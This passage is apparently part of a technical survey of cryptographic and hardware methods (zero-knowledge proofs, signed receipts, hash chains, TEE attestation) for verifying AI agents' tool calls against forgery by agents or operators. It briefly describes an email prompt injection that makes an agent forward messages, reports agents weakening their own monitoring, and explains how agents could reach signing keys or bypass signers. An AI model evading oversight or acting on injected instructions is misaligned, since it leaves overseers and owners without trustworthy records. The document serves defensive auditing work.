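The simulator's advantage becomes a security problem if anyone else has it. In Groth16, the widely used proof system that Zhou chose, the setup starts from secret random numbers. zkSecurity's *The First ZK Exploits Happened, and They Weren't What We Expected* explains that anyone who keeps those numbers can forge proofs. The numbers are a trapdoor, a secret that makes an otherwise infeasible task easy. Whoever runs the setup must therefore destroy them, but nobody can check afterwards that no copy remains.

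The standard precaution is a ceremony in which many participants each add their own randomness. The result is safe if at least one of them is honest and destroys their share. The first phase of a Groth16 ceremony can serve many applications, but the second is specific to each set of equations, so ten tools with separate hand-written equations would need ten second phases. An operator that ran the whole setup alone could keep the secret randomness and forge proofs, much as it can forge MAC receipts.

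In early 2026, zkSecurity reported the first two known exploits of proof systems in live use. Both affected blockchain applications whose developers had not completed the Groth16 setup, which made it possible to forge proofs without knowing any secret. In one case, well-meaning hackers withdrew tokens worth about $1.4 million to keep them from thieves. In the other, an attacker took the application's entire balance of about $5,000.

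Other proof systems need no secret setup. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes one for language models, implemented as ZK-DeepSeek. STARK-based zkVMs, whose proofs rely mainly on hash functions, also have no trapdoor.

### Flaws in the software

A soundness theorem applies to the mathematical scheme, but the owner relies on software that implements it. In the toy example, if a developer left out the equation b·d = 0, the system would accept a count of five. Honest proofs would still pass, so ordinary testing might never reveal the mistake.

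Errors of this kind have occurred in widely used zkVMs. *CVE-2025-52484 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), records a missing constraint in three versions of the RISC Zero zkVM. The flaw affected basic instructions, including division, and exposed verifiers to a malicious prover. In *Arguzz*, Hochrainer, Wüstholz and Christakis (2025) tested six zkVMs automatically. They generated pairs of programs that should behave identically, combined each pair into one program with a known output, and introduced deliberate faults to see whether the zkVM would still accept the run. They found eleven bugs across three of the zkVMs. One, in RISC Zero code that auditors had already examined, earned a $50,000 reward.

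OtterSec's *Unfaithful Claims* (March 2026) reported that six proof systems, including the zkVMs Jolt and Nexus, could be made to accept mathematically impossible statements. Later that year, zkSecurity used an AI auditor to find a critical flaw in a library for programs that run on OpenVM, another zkVM. OpenVM's proof system was sound, but programs that used the library could accept false results from a cryptographic check. The developers fixed the flaw in version 1.6.0.

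These flaws are worse for an owner than for most users of cryptography, because the operator is the prover and can choose when to exploit one. A soundness bug helps every prover who knows about it until the verifiers update their software, while a stolen MAC key helps only the thief. However, outsiders can inspect an open-source proof system and find its bugs, but they can't inspect how an operator uses a private key.

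Even a flawless zkVM proves only what the compiled program did. *Proving the Wrong Program* points out that a compiler bug can change a program's behaviour before the zkVM runs it. The zkVM then produces a valid proof of the wrong program. A search tool whose source code counts correctly could return a count of five instead of three, even with an honest operator and a sound proof. Some compiler bugs can't affect a zkVM because it supports only a small set of instructions, but switching off the compiler's optimisations is not a realistic defence against the rest. An owner who checks the source code therefore also has to trust the compiler that produced the program behind the commitment.

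## Receipts issued inside the operator's own systems

Web proofs need an outside party, and succinct proofs are slow to generate. Several products avoid both problems by having the operator's own software issue a receipt for each call. Only parties that can use the signing key can forge these receipts, but the operator is one of them, because it can use any software key on a machine it controls. The receipts therefore can't protect an owner against a dishonest operator, wherever the operator keeps the key inside the deployment boundary. The key's location still matters for the three weaker adversaries: a model that only writes text, an agent that can run code, and an outsider who has taken over the runtime.

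### Three places to keep the key

In the simplest design, the runtime process holds the key, as in ZeroClaw. This protects the key from a model that only writes text, but not reliably from an agent that can run code.

A second design puts the key in a separate process between the agent and its tools, as Pipelock, an open-source firewall for AI agents, does. In *Mediator Receipts*, Pipelock's developer, Waldrep, argues that such a process can keep an accurate record even when the agent misbehaves. Suppose hidden instructions in an email persuade the agent to forward two messages to a stranger. Pipelock records the agent's request, and the agent has no key with which to sign a different account of it.

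The separation depends on how well the operating system isolates the two processes from each other. If both run under the same user account, the agent's shell may be able to read the key file. Maxwell, whose Epistemic Guard has a similar design, therefore wants the signing process to run under its own user account or in a container when the agent's code is untrusted. Waldrep concedes that running Pipelock under the agent's account turns the second design back into the first.

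The key can also go to a gateway, a server the operator runs that all the agent's actions must pass through. *Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) divides the work among four components. A planner, which contains the language model, proposes an action. The gateway allows or denies the action and signs the decision. An "effector" carries out the action if it is allowed, and a recorder signs and stores the history. Only the effector holds the credentials for changing anything. In the mailbox case, it would have the mail password, so a hijacked planner could not forward messages without going through the gateway.

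The table shows which adversaries each design prevents from creating a valid receipt for a call that never happened. It assumes that the gateway runs on a different machine from the agent.

| Where the key is | Text-only model | Agent that can run code | Compromised runtime | Dishonest operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime's process | Yes | Only if its tools can't reach the key | No | No |
| Separate process | Yes | Yes, with a separate user account or container | Yes, unless the attacker controls the whole machine | No |
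| Operator-run gateway | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the attacker also breaks into the gateway | No |

A "yes" applies only to forgery. A compromised runtime can still make harmful calls and get genuine receipts for them. It can also tell the model that the search returned five messages, although that would not match the receipt. If the agent can reach the mail server without going through the signing process, calls made that way leave no receipt. Maxwell notes that direct shell access or a built-in web tool gives an agent such a route.

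The last column is the same for all three designs because the operator administers every process and server in them. Rhodes and Kang acknowledge this kind of limit. They prove that anyone who gets a false history accepted must have forged a signature, found two inputs with the same hash, or benefited from a deployment failure, such as a change that never reached the recorder. Their security bound includes the probabilities of deployment failures as separate terms, which operational controls have to keep small. A dishonest operator could turn those controls off, which would make failure certain, and the bound would then guarantee nothing. Their theorem also assumes that the gateway's and recorder's keys are safe from the adversary, so it doesn't cover an adversary who owns both the gateway and the recorder.

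The gateway adds little overhead compared with a succinct proof. In a prototype on one machine, it added about 2.7 milliseconds to a minimal run and 4.4% to the time for batches of simultaneous tasks.

Waldrep ranks signers in a similar order. An agent that signs its own receipts provides "self-attestation", a separate process inside the operator's systems provides "deployment-internal attestation", and a party outside the operator is a "third-party witness". Waldrep places Pipelock in the second category and says an outside signer is planned but not built.

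Waldrep also recommends the middle class for auditors and regulated industries. This is reasonable when the auditor suspects the agent, but much less so when the auditor suspects the company that runs it. Waldrep compares self-signed receipts to accounts a company prepares itself, and separately signed ones to accounts signed by an auditor. By that comparison, Pipelock is closer to the company's internal audit department. Stopping a dishonest operator requires keeping the key where the operator can't use it, such as in tamper-resistant hardware or, in Figuera's design, with the service that receives the call.

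### Epistemic Guard and its tests

Epistemic Guard, which Maxwell published in November 2026, is the most thoroughly documented example of the separate-process design. Its proxy handles calls made through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. For each call it does the following:

1. Before it starts a tool server, it removes signing secrets from the settings that the server inherits, so that a compromised server can't sign receipts.
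2. It passes on the agent's request and watches the reply.
3. It records one of four outcomes: the call succeeded, the tool reported an error, the server rejected the request before executing it, or the server crashed partway through.
4. It signs a receipt with Ed25519, a standard digital signature scheme, and adds the receipt to a log.

The receipt contains the arguments and a hash of the output.

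The log is a Merkle tree. The proxy hashes each receipt, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single hash, the root, remains. Anyone who has the root can check that a receipt belongs to the log without reading the others. For a log of 200 receipts, the check needs at most eight extra hashes.

Maxwell reports perfect scores on the tests of the proxy, the log and a related database that stores the agent's long-term memory.

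| Test | Passed |
|---|---|
| Find a genuine receipt in the log | 200 of 200 |
| Reject an altered receipt | 200 of 200 |
| Record the right outcome, including errors and crashes | 40 of 40 |
| Keep the log in order when four threads write at once | 100 of 100 |
| Reject replayed, reordered or malformed entries | 4 of 4 |
| Block unauthorised writes to the memory database | 100 of 100 |

These results show that the software works as designed when a forger lacks the key. They are much weaker evidence that an agent can't get the key. The check for leaks covered the settings passed to tool servers, and none of the tests had an agent with shell access search for the key on the same machine. Maxwell leaves attacks on the operating system's kernel out of scope. Tool servers that return false replies are also out of scope, since the proxy would sign those replies too.

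On Maxwell's 250 prepared examples, the prose checker was right 93.2% of the time, while two language models used as judges were right 86.8% and 86.4% of the time. The checker took about 18 milliseconds per answer, and the judges took about 80. When Maxwell withheld the receipts, the checker's accuracy fell to 84.8%. As in the live test, all of the loss came from false alarms, which rose from 10% to 27% of sound answers. Receipts could not help on the 100 examples from conversations without tools, and the checker scored 91% on these either way. Maxwell and AI raters supplied the labels, so the accuracy figures depend partly on one person's judgement of what counts as an unsupported claim.

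### Changing a MAC into a signature

Epistemic Guard signs its receipts, whereas NabaOS and ZeroClaw use a message authentication code (MAC). An auditor can therefore check Epistemic Guard's receipts, and pass them on for others to check, without being able to forge any.

But the change does not make the record accurate. If the operator's software recorded five messages when the search returned three, the owner, an auditor and a court would all find the signature valid even though the number was wrong.

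The same limit appears in *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026), which proposes a common format for signed receipts about agents' tool calls. It is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's standards. Farley's company makes software that issues such receipts, but the draft still sets strict rules for people who rely on them. According to Farley, a signature proves only that the signer asserted what the receipt contains.

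The checker must get the public key through an independent channel. If it accepted a key enclosed in the receipt, anyone could create a new key pair, sign an invented record and enclose the matching public key. Farley calls this "strictly worse than no signature at all" because it gives false assurance. *CATP* (2026), a system for authorising and auditing the actions of local agents, also requires an independent channel for the key. Its description adds that a signature can't recover details the signer left out.

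The draft also lets a receipt cite supporting evidence from another organisation. A checker may count that evidence as independent only if the other organisation signed it with a key that the checker obtained separately and knows to be outside the receipt signer's control. Otherwise an operator could sign a supporting statement with a second key of its own and pass it off as another organisation's. Even genuine evidence isn't tied to a particular receipt, so the operator can attach the same statement to many receipts.

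The draft's main type of receipt records that a policy allowed or denied a call, but it doesn't show whether the tool then ran or what it returned. The draft also forbids raw tool arguments in receipts, although an optional field can hold a hash of the input or output. For the mailbox search, a basic receipt of this type would show that the agent had permission to search, but it wouldn't answer any of the owner's five questions. Farley says that a second receipt, issued after the call, has to record the execution, but none of the draft's six receipt types is specifically for that purpose.

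Signatures do have one advantage over MACs against a dishonest operator. With a shared MAC key, the operator could claim that the owner made the receipt for five messages, but the owner can't make the operator's signature. If the mail provider's records show three messages, the owner has evidence that the operator's key signed a false figure. The operator could still claim that somebody stole the key. That excuse has some merit, because Farley warns that a stolen key makes every receipt signed with it suspect.

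### Hash chains

Signing each receipt separately does not prevent someone from removing one. A hash chain makes some removals visible by putting the hash of each receipt into the next. Suppose receipt 1 records the mailbox search, receipt 2 the forwarding of two messages, and receipt 3 a calendar lookup. If someone deletes receipt 2, the hash in receipt 3 won't match receipt 1.

But receipt 3 is the last one, so deleting it leaves a shorter chain whose links and signatures are all still valid. Farley considers this the most important omission to guard against, because the receipt an operator most wants to hide is usually recent. To detect the deletion, a checker needs a separate signed statement of the number of receipts and the last hash.

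An issuer with the key can also hide deletions from the middle of the chain by rebuilding it. For example, it can remove receipt 2, put the hash of receipt 1 into receipt 3 and sign receipt 3 again, which leaves the chain internally consistent. *Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026) describes the same weakness in an open-source package that keeps a hash chain of an agent's actions. An operator could delete the records of an embarrassing day, recompute the hashes and give the customer a file that passes every check.

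### Keys that the issuer erases

Anyone who steals an ordinary signing key can forge receipts dated before the theft. Forward-secure logging prevents this by changing the key after every entry and erasing the old one. In *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, Ma and Tsudik credit Bellare and Yee, who began publishing on the problem in 1997, with the first definition of this security property. Schneier and Kelsey's *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (1998) gave a similar construction that many later systems build on.

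Their setting has two machines. An untrusted machine writes the log, and a trusted one elsewhere checks it later. At the start the two share a secret key A₀. Leaving out the encryption that Schneier and Kelsey also apply, the untrusted machine adds entry number j, with content Dⱼ, as follows:

1. It extends the hash chain: Yⱼ = H(Yⱼ₋₁, Dⱼ).
2. It computes a MAC on the new end of the chain: Zⱼ = MAC(Aⱼ, Yⱼ).
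3. It derives the next key, Aⱼ₊₁ = H("Increment Hash", Aⱼ), and erases Aⱼ.

The trusted machine still has A₀, so it can compute every later key and check every tag. Computing an earlier key from a later one is infeasible because H is a one-way function. Suppose the mailbox search is entry 10 and an intruder takes over the logging machine after entry 50. The intruder finds A₅₁ and can forge anything from entry 51 onwards. To change entry 10 so that it reports five messages instead of three, the intruder would need A₁₀, which no longer exists on that machine.

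ZeroClaw, by contrast, uses one key for as long as its process runs, so anyone who stole that key could forge tags for earlier calls as well as later ones.

Schneier and Kelsey note that no security measure, including theirs, can protect log entries written after a break-in, since the intruder then controls what the machine writes. They add that cryptography can't stop an intruder from deleting old entries. It can only reveal the deletion, and only once the machine next communicates with the trusted machine.

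Ma and Tsudik found that in both early designs an intruder could delete the most recent entries without detection, because the trusted machine doesn't know how many to expect. An intruder could also alter some earlier entries, and a person who checked the log on the untrusted machine could be deceived until the trusted machine received the full log and checked every tag. Their remedy combines each new tag with a single running tag and erases the separate ones. The intruder can't remove an entry's contribution from the running tag, so it no longer matches a shortened log.

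Holt's Logcrypt combines changing keys with public verification, so a third party can check the log without help from a trusted machine that holds a secret. This description comes from the literature summary in *VCT* (2026), which describes a system for verifiable records of conversations with language models.

This scheme protects an honest operator who suffers a break-in. A dishonest operator controls the log from the first entry and can keep a copy of A₀ instead of erasing it, then derive every later key and rewrite the log. Schneier and Kelsey mention logs kept by a person who might want to "rewrite history", but their method assumes that the machine erases its old keys. If that person controls ordinary hardware, nobody else can confirm the erasure.

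### Anchoring the log somewhere else

An operator can still rewrite a log that it alone holds. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), a proposal for recording agents' communications and approvals, points out that even an append-only log requires trust in the operator if the log is kept in the operator's own systems. Anchoring partly addresses this by regularly sending a short summary of the log to a place where the operator can't change it.

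Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, describe and test such a system. It collects the agent's actions into batches and builds a Merkle tree over each one. If Mₜ is the root of batch t, the system computes

Rₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁)

and publishes Rₜ on a public blockchain, where nobody can alter it later. Because each value depends on the one before, a missing batch leaves a visible gap. The blockchain receives only hashes, so the content of the owner's messages stays private.

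In the mailbox case, suppose the operator's log records "three" when the system publishes the batch. If the operator changes the number to "five" a month later to help its side in a dispute with the owner, the altered record won't match the published value. Unlike a hash chain alone, the published value also prevents the operator from showing the owner one history and an auditor another, because both can check what they received against it.

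An operator that records "five" at the time of the call can anchor the false record as easily as a true one. With anchoring, an operator that wants to lie must do so early, before it knows which lies will be useful. This hinders an operator that wants to cover up a mistake, but does little to stop one that planned the deception.

The interval between anchors sets how long the operator can alter a record before an anchor protects it. With batches of 100 actions, up to 99 recent actions are not yet anchored. Bindschaedler and colleagues put the cost at $2.30 for 100,000 actions, or about a quarter of a cent per anchor. At that price, anchoring each of those actions separately would cost about $230. The software adds about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per action. In tests on synthetic workloads, it detected every edit, deletion, reordering and conflicting history, with no false alarms.

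Those tests concern records that had reached the log. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude coverage (completeness in the everyday sense) from their goals. If an action never reaches the recorder, there is no record to anchor. The blockchain also doesn't store the records, so an operator can refuse to produce them. The owner would then know that a record existed but not what it contained, unless the owner and operator had agreed in advance who would keep copies.

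Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a transparency log or a timestamping service cheaper and simpler than a blockchain when the parties can agree on one beforehand, and they reserve the blockchain for parties who share no trusted intermediary. The halo-record package relies on an outside witness that stores only the count of records and the latest hash. With any of these methods, the summary has to be stored outside the operator's control. Zorz notes that a witness run by the vendor proves nothing to the customer, and Farley warns that whoever can delete the receipts can also delete a summary stored beside them.

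### When the owner runs the agent

Many agents are run by the people or companies that use them. Someone who runs an agent on a personal computer, or a company that runs one for its own staff, has no reason to forge receipts. Their only worry may be that the model will invent a search or misreport the result. Basu's case for receipts assumes that the model has no access to the key, which can be true in this setting. Requiring a notary or a succinct proof would add overhead and protect only against forgery by the owner.

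Developers of stronger systems also consider simpler records adequate for internal use. Waldrep considers receipts signed in the agent's own process sufficient when only the team that runs the agent will read them. For internal audits, Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend a hash chain on storage that can't be overwritten, without any blockchain. Their tests also suggest that structured records are useful even without the cryptography. In a search for decisions by safety rules, a structured query returned only relevant records, while about 1 in 77 results from a plain text search was relevant.

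The premise is less likely to hold for an agent that can run commands. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had weakened the monitoring meant to oversee them. A personal coding agent often runs under its owner's account and can read most of what the owner can read, which may include a signing key on disk. Without having to trust anyone new, the owner can move the signer to a separate account, as Maxwell advises, and block any route to the tools that bypasses the signer.

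## Hardware attestation and keys the operator should not be able to read

An operator can sign whatever it likes with a software key stored on any of its own machines. Some processors have a protected area that the operator cannot read, even on a machine it controls. A program in that area can create a key for signing receipts that never leaves the area, and the processor can certify to the owner which program holds the key. The owner then has to trust the chipmaker, the program, and everyone with physical access to the server.

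### From isolated code to a signed receipt

The protected area is a trusted execution environment, or TEE. The processor encrypts the TEE's memory and keeps out all other software on the machine, including the operating system. Intel's SGX protects a single program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine.

Remote attestation lets a program in a TEE show a distant checker what it is. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan et al., 2026) sets out the basic steps, and *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono et al., 2025) adds a key that the program makes for itself. To apply this procedure to the mailbox, with a signing key for receipts, let P be a short public program that searches the mailbox and signs receipts.

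1. The operator loads P into the TEE. The operator can still stop P or cut its connection, but can't read or change its memory.
2. The hardware computes a hash of P's code as it loads. This hash is the measurement, m.
3. P generates a key pair inside the TEE and keeps the private key there. Call the public key pk.
4. The owner sends a fresh random number n, and P asks the hardware for a signed statement, or quote. The hardware signs with an attestation key AK: quote = Sign(AK; m, H(pk ‖ n)).
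5. The operator passes on the quote, along with certificates that link AK to a root key published by the chipmaker.
6. The owner checks the certificates, compares m with their own hash of P, and checks that the quote contains the right pk and n.
7. P searches the mailbox and signs the receipt with its private key.

One attestation quote for a receipt key covers all later receipts made with that key. Jin and colleagues use no receipt key and instead put a hash of the user's input and the agent's response into a new quote each time. Making a quote takes about 98 milliseconds and checking one takes about 5.

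### Which code holds the key

If every check passes, the owner knows that a genuine TEE loaded P and that P made the key. What a receipt proves then depends on P's code. If P connects to the mail server itself and signs only what it receives, a receipt for three messages shows that the call happened and what its input and output were. P also holds the session keys for the encrypted connection, so the operator can't use them to forge the server's reply.

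But P might instead sign records from an ordinary runtime outside the TEE. The quote would be just as valid, and the operator could submit a record of five messages and get it signed. An owner who checks the measurement but neither reads the code nor relies on someone who has read it could not tell these two programs apart.

A quote also doesn't show that P is correct. If P has a bug that counts some messages twice, the TEE will run P with the bug and the quote will still be valid. The quote doesn't show that data from outside is true, either. In Jin and colleagues' design, the measured program specifies which outside services it contacts and how, but the verifier must decide whether to trust those services.

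Attesting the tool server too is one way to learn more about a reply. The survey *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) describes AttestMCP, which extends the Model Context Protocol so that servers can attest their capabilities and authenticate their messages. AttestMCP works only for tools whose providers adopt it, whereas a TEE on the agent's side can contact any mail server.

Finally, the measurement does not cover anything loaded after it is taken. Jin and colleagues load the developer's private agent after the measurement to keep its instructions secret. If a flaw let that agent run commands inside the TEE, the agent could bypass the measured code. They suggest accepting only text prompts from the developer, not programs. Zhou's objection to BAID applies here too, since an attested agent can still silently acquire new tools.

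### Signature cards in the theory of proofs

In the theoretical paper *Proof-Carrying Data and Hearsay Arguments from Signature Cards* (2010), Chiesa and Tromer give every prover a similar trusted device, with a signing key that the prover can use but not read. They want a proof to cover work done by a chain of parties who don't trust one another. For example, one party might count Alice's messages in an archive and a second might add that count to a monthly total. The proof attached to the total has to cover both steps. In their approach, which they call proof-carrying data, each party proves that it did its own step correctly and that the data it received came with a valid proof.

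The card itself is simple. Given an input x, it picks a fresh random string r, signs the two together, and returns

r and Sign(x ‖ r).

The card signs any x, true or false, so its signature on "five messages" is no evidence that there are five. The proofs need the card mainly for its randomness. Short proofs of this kind depend on spot checks. The prover commits to a long record of the computation, and random choices then determine which parts it must reveal. In an interactive proof, the verifier makes those choices. In a single-message proof, the card makes them, and its signature shows that the prover didn't pick convenient ones.

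Cryptographers often get this randomness from a hash function, which their security proofs treat as perfectly random. That doesn't work for a chain of proofs, because each proof has to treat the checking of the previous one as an ordinary computation, and no program can compute a perfectly random function. A card avoids this problem because an ordinary program can check its signature. The card also helps with knowledge soundness, because the extractor can find the witnesses among the inputs that provers gave to their cards. It doesn't have to rerun each prover in the chain, which could multiply the work at every step.

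The construction depends on the key staying in the card, because a prover that extracted it could choose an r that makes the verifier accept false statements.

A card signs everything it is given, so the proof has to establish that the computation was right. In a TEE, the receipt key signs only what a known program gives it, so the owner can do without the proof but has to trust far more complicated hardware.

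*Agent Authenticator* (2026), a design for agents' login keys, makes a similar distinction in its assurance levels. At the lowest level, the key has no hardware isolation. At the middle level, a dedicated security chip holds the key but the software around it is not isolated. Only the highest level also isolates and measures the agent's code. At the middle level, neither an intruder nor a dishonest operator can copy the key, but an intruder may be able to use it for as long as the break-in lasts, and the operator may be able to use it indefinitely.

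### Proxies in trusted hardware

A proxy inside a TEE can also stand between an agent and a website. Town Crier, a 2016 system that supplied website data to blockchain programs, used Intel's SGX this way. The proxy opens the encrypted connection, checks the website's certificate, and attests to what it sent and received. The website needs no changes, and the proxy avoids the slow joint computation that most web proofs require.

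Grigor and colleagues report that VET's version adds about 1% to 20% overhead to a direct call. Its drawback is privacy, because the proxy handles every request and reply in plain text. For a mailbox search, that would include the login credentials and the messages. The TEE therefore has to keep this data confidential as well as run the right code.

Grigor and colleagues consider secrecy harder to guarantee than integrity, because an attacker who can change the code can make it leak data, but one who can only read the data can't necessarily change the code. Their trading agent, VeriTrade, therefore uses the proxy only for public market data.

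In a test over 32 rounds, running a web-proof notary inside a TEE increased total time by about 12%, from 136 seconds with an ordinary notary to 152 seconds. A break-in at such a notary could expose its signing key but not the owner's mail.

### Attested agents and their overhead

Omega, the system by Bodea and colleagues, protects much more than a proxy does. It runs many agents inside one confidential virtual machine, with a graphics processor that has its own protection, so the language model is protected too. The agents have no network access of their own. They hand each tool call to an orchestrator, which checks it against the user's policy, records it and forwards it if the policy allows.

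In the mailbox case, a policy could allow searches and forbid forwarding. The owner would receive the answer, the relevant part of the log, and an attestation report covering the input, the policy and the result. Omega also numbers its stored log entries with a trusted counter, which reveals an operator's attempt to substitute an older copy.

This comes closer to covering every call than an ordinary log does, because an agent inside Omega has no other route to its tools. It doesn't cover calls the operator makes from another machine with the mailbox password.

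Bodea and colleagues used an automated prover to verify the attestation protocol. They proved that if the report passes the user's checks, a genuine Omega instance computed the result. The proof assumes that the hardware's own attestation works.

On web tasks, each turn took on average 7% longer in Omega than in ordinary virtual machines and 36% longer than in containers, a lighter form of isolation. These figures exclude measurement time. Attesting the platform takes 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 and the agent 1.6, but Omega can reuse most of this work. Attesting an input and output adds about 0.2 seconds. The prototype lacked the hardware barrier meant to separate agents from the orchestrator, so it did not yet have the full isolation on which Omega's logs depend. Bodea and colleagues estimate that the barrier would add at most 0.03%.

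Jin and colleagues address the narrower problem of checking a developer's claim that an agent runs behind a certain guardrail, a program that filters unsafe or false responses. The measured program contains the guardrail and passes all the agent's inputs and outputs through it. In simulated attacks, verification caught all 10 altered guardrails, all 100 altered quotes and all 100 altered responses. It would therefore catch an operator that changed "three" to "five" after the response left the TEE.

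The quote shows only that the guardrail ran, so an error by the model could still go uncaught. One guardrail that Jin and colleagues tested flagged just 54% of unsafe messages, and they warn that developers should not advertise the system as proof of safety.

When OpenClaw, an open-source agent, ran on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, its responses took 25% longer on one set of questions and 38% longer on another, although times varied widely from one response to the next. The rented machine cost 18.5 times as much as a basic one because the enclave needs more memory, but that was still only 19 cents an hour.

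*ACLE-MCP* (2026) uses attestation to decide whether a remote tool call may go ahead. When its developers switched off the attestation check, 30 of 190 test attacks got through, all involving compromised, substituted or mismatched software. The prototype does not yet use production hardware attestation, so its timings are weak evidence of how long real attestation quotes would take.

| System | Compared with | Added time |
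|---|---|---|
| VET's proxy | Direct call | About 1–20% |
| Omega | Ordinary virtual machines | 7% per turn |
| Omega | Containers | 36% per turn |
| Jin and colleagues | Same agent outside a TEE | 25–38% per response |
| ACLE-MCP | Authorisation without attestation | 25.7% (95th percentile) |

For local tools and models, Grigor and colleagues estimate that a TEE takes 1 to 1.3 times as long as ordinary execution, while succinct proofs take roughly 100 to 10,000 times as long. Speed is the main attraction of trusted hardware, but the evidence it produces is reliable only if the attestation keys stay secret.

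### The key extractions of 2025

In September and October 2025, three sets of results showed that people with physical access to a server could defeat these protections cheaply. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University extracted an SGX attestation key. KU Leuven announced Battering RAM, an attack that used a device costing less than €50 and, according to SecurityWeek, broke both SGX and SEV-SNP.

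WireTap and Battering RAM worked on servers with DDR4 memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on machines with the newer DDR5, including machines that Intel's system rated as fully trusted and up to date.

| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection broken | SGX | SGX, SEV-SNP | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP |
| What failed | Secrecy of an attestation key | Secrecy and integrity of SGX's protected memory | Secrecy of Intel attestation keys, and of signing keys inside an AMD virtual machine |
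| What an attacker could forge | SGX quotes | Quotes, if the attacker goes on to take an attestation key | SGX and TDX quotes |
| Equipment | Under $1,000 | Under €50 | Under $1,000 |

Schneier (2025) notes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that TEE.fail also requires control of the operating system's kernel. That is an obstacle for a burglar but not for an operator, which already controls the kernel on its own server. The attack takes three minutes according to the account Schneier quotes, but about 15 minutes according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual. The same essay gives a time of under 45 minutes for WireTap.

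With an extracted attestation key, an operator could run any program outside the TEE, sign a quote identifying the program as P, and include its own receipt key. It could then sign a receipt for five messages. The certificates, measurement and random number would all pass the owner's checks.

Chuang and colleagues demonstrated this kind of deception on real software. They presented another computer's attestation as their own and passed the checks for NVIDIA's protected graphics processors while running the workload without any protection. According to the Ritual engineer's essay, the WireTap researchers used a forged attestation to join a blockchain's test network and obtain a secret that its members share.

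The results also weaken the separation between secrecy and integrity that Grigor and colleagues rely on. An attestation key is a secret held in protected memory, so an attacker who can read that memory but not change it may still be able to forge quotes. If so, the owner can no longer tell which code ran.

### The vendors' replies

Intel (2025) responded that WireTap and Battering RAM fall outside the protection its memory encryption offers and that it would not issue a vulnerability number for them. It added that an optional integrity mode on some newer processors gives additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel kept the same position when TEE.fail appeared (Intel, *TEE.fail*, 2025). According to the Ritual engineer's essay, AMD also considers these attacks out of scope and plans no firmware updates.

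Chuang and colleagues say Intel told them that a microcode update, the usual way to fix a processor, cannot change the memory encryption. They expect attacks of this type to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

The vendors' position is reasonable for a company that rents servers from a large cloud provider and trusts the provider's physical security. It is much less helpful to an owner who wants protection from the operator. Chuang and colleagues point out that many applications use TEEs precisely so that users don't have to trust the operator, although the vendors rely on the operator for physical security. Omega has the same gap. Bodea and colleagues assume an adversary who controls the whole cloud infrastructure, but they exclude physical attacks.

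Some affected projects dispute how much the demonstrations show. Flashbots, which develops blockchain software, replied that the researchers had attacked a test version of its BuilderNet system in a laboratory, and that the attack did not represent the live system's security.

### When the operator has the machine

An ordinary attestation quote identifies the code and the type of processor but not the machine's location. Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* explains that a valid attestation looks the same whether the server is in a major data centre or a garage. An operator could therefore claim to rent from a reputable cloud provider while using a key extracted from a machine in its own office. The operator needs only one such machine, because the extracted key can sign quotes for programs running anywhere.

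Most of the work since the attacks has tried to show where the hardware is or who controls it. In *Proof of Cloud*, Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) combine the processor's quote with evidence from a separate security chip in the server. The data centre vouches for the chip, and the verifier checks that both pieces of evidence describe the same machine. Rezabek and colleagues tested the design on Google's cloud. Flashbots, which helped develop it, says its main practical limitation is that cloud providers have to give customers access to the chip and support measured boot.

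Intel's approach is simpler. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) specifies a signed statement that a particular machine's hardware belongs to a named owner, such as a cloud company. The verifier checks that the machine's identifier in the quote matches the one in the statement. Cloud companies and other fleet managers sign these statements, not Intel.

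The specification is still a draft. It has no built-in way to revoke a statement, and Intel's software makes statements valid for five years by default, during which a server could change hands. Flashbots notes that a factory reset gives the machine a new identifier, which makes old statements useless, but someone has to remember to do the reset. Intel has released a first version of its generator tool, which so far extracts the identifiers.

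A third design, *TEE Anchor* (2026), has organisations endorse their own machines across several makes of processor. It adds only about 5 milliseconds to verifying an Intel quote.

The large cloud providers differ in whether their attestations identify the host. According to the Ritual engineer's essay, attestations from Microsoft's Azure include a certificate that ties the machine to Azure, while Google signs no comparable statement for its standard confidential virtual machines. Amazon signs Nitro attestations itself, which identifies it as the host. But according to the essay, Nitro lacks the kind of memory encryption that Intel and AMD offer, so it doesn't protect against an Amazon insider with physical access.

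Such statements help an owner most when the operator rents its servers from a company with no stake in the agent's answers. The operator then can't reach the hardware, and would need help from the cloud provider or one of its staff to forge a receipt. If the operator has its own data centre, an honest ownership statement will name the operator. The owner then knows who could have extracted the keys, but has no technical assurance that the operator didn't. The same is true when a cloud company runs the agent on its own servers.

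In those cases attestation still offers some protection, because a dishonest operator has to carry out a physical attack instead of using a key stored in a file. Such an attack takes planning and may involve several employees. That may deter a large company with a reputation to lose, but it is unlikely to stop a small operator who has easy physical access to the server, $1,000 to spend and more than that to gain from a false receipt.

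## Receipts signed by the service that was called, and calls that leave none

The service that the agent calls can hold the signing key, which removes the need for trusted hardware to keep it secret on a machine the operator controls. In the mailbox case, the mail server would sign a record of the search, and neither the agent nor the operator would have the key. Figuera proposed a protocol of this kind, Sello, in May 2026. Its receipts are hard to forge, but it needs the cooperation of every service the agent uses, and it gives the owner no way to confirm that none are missing.

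### How Sello works

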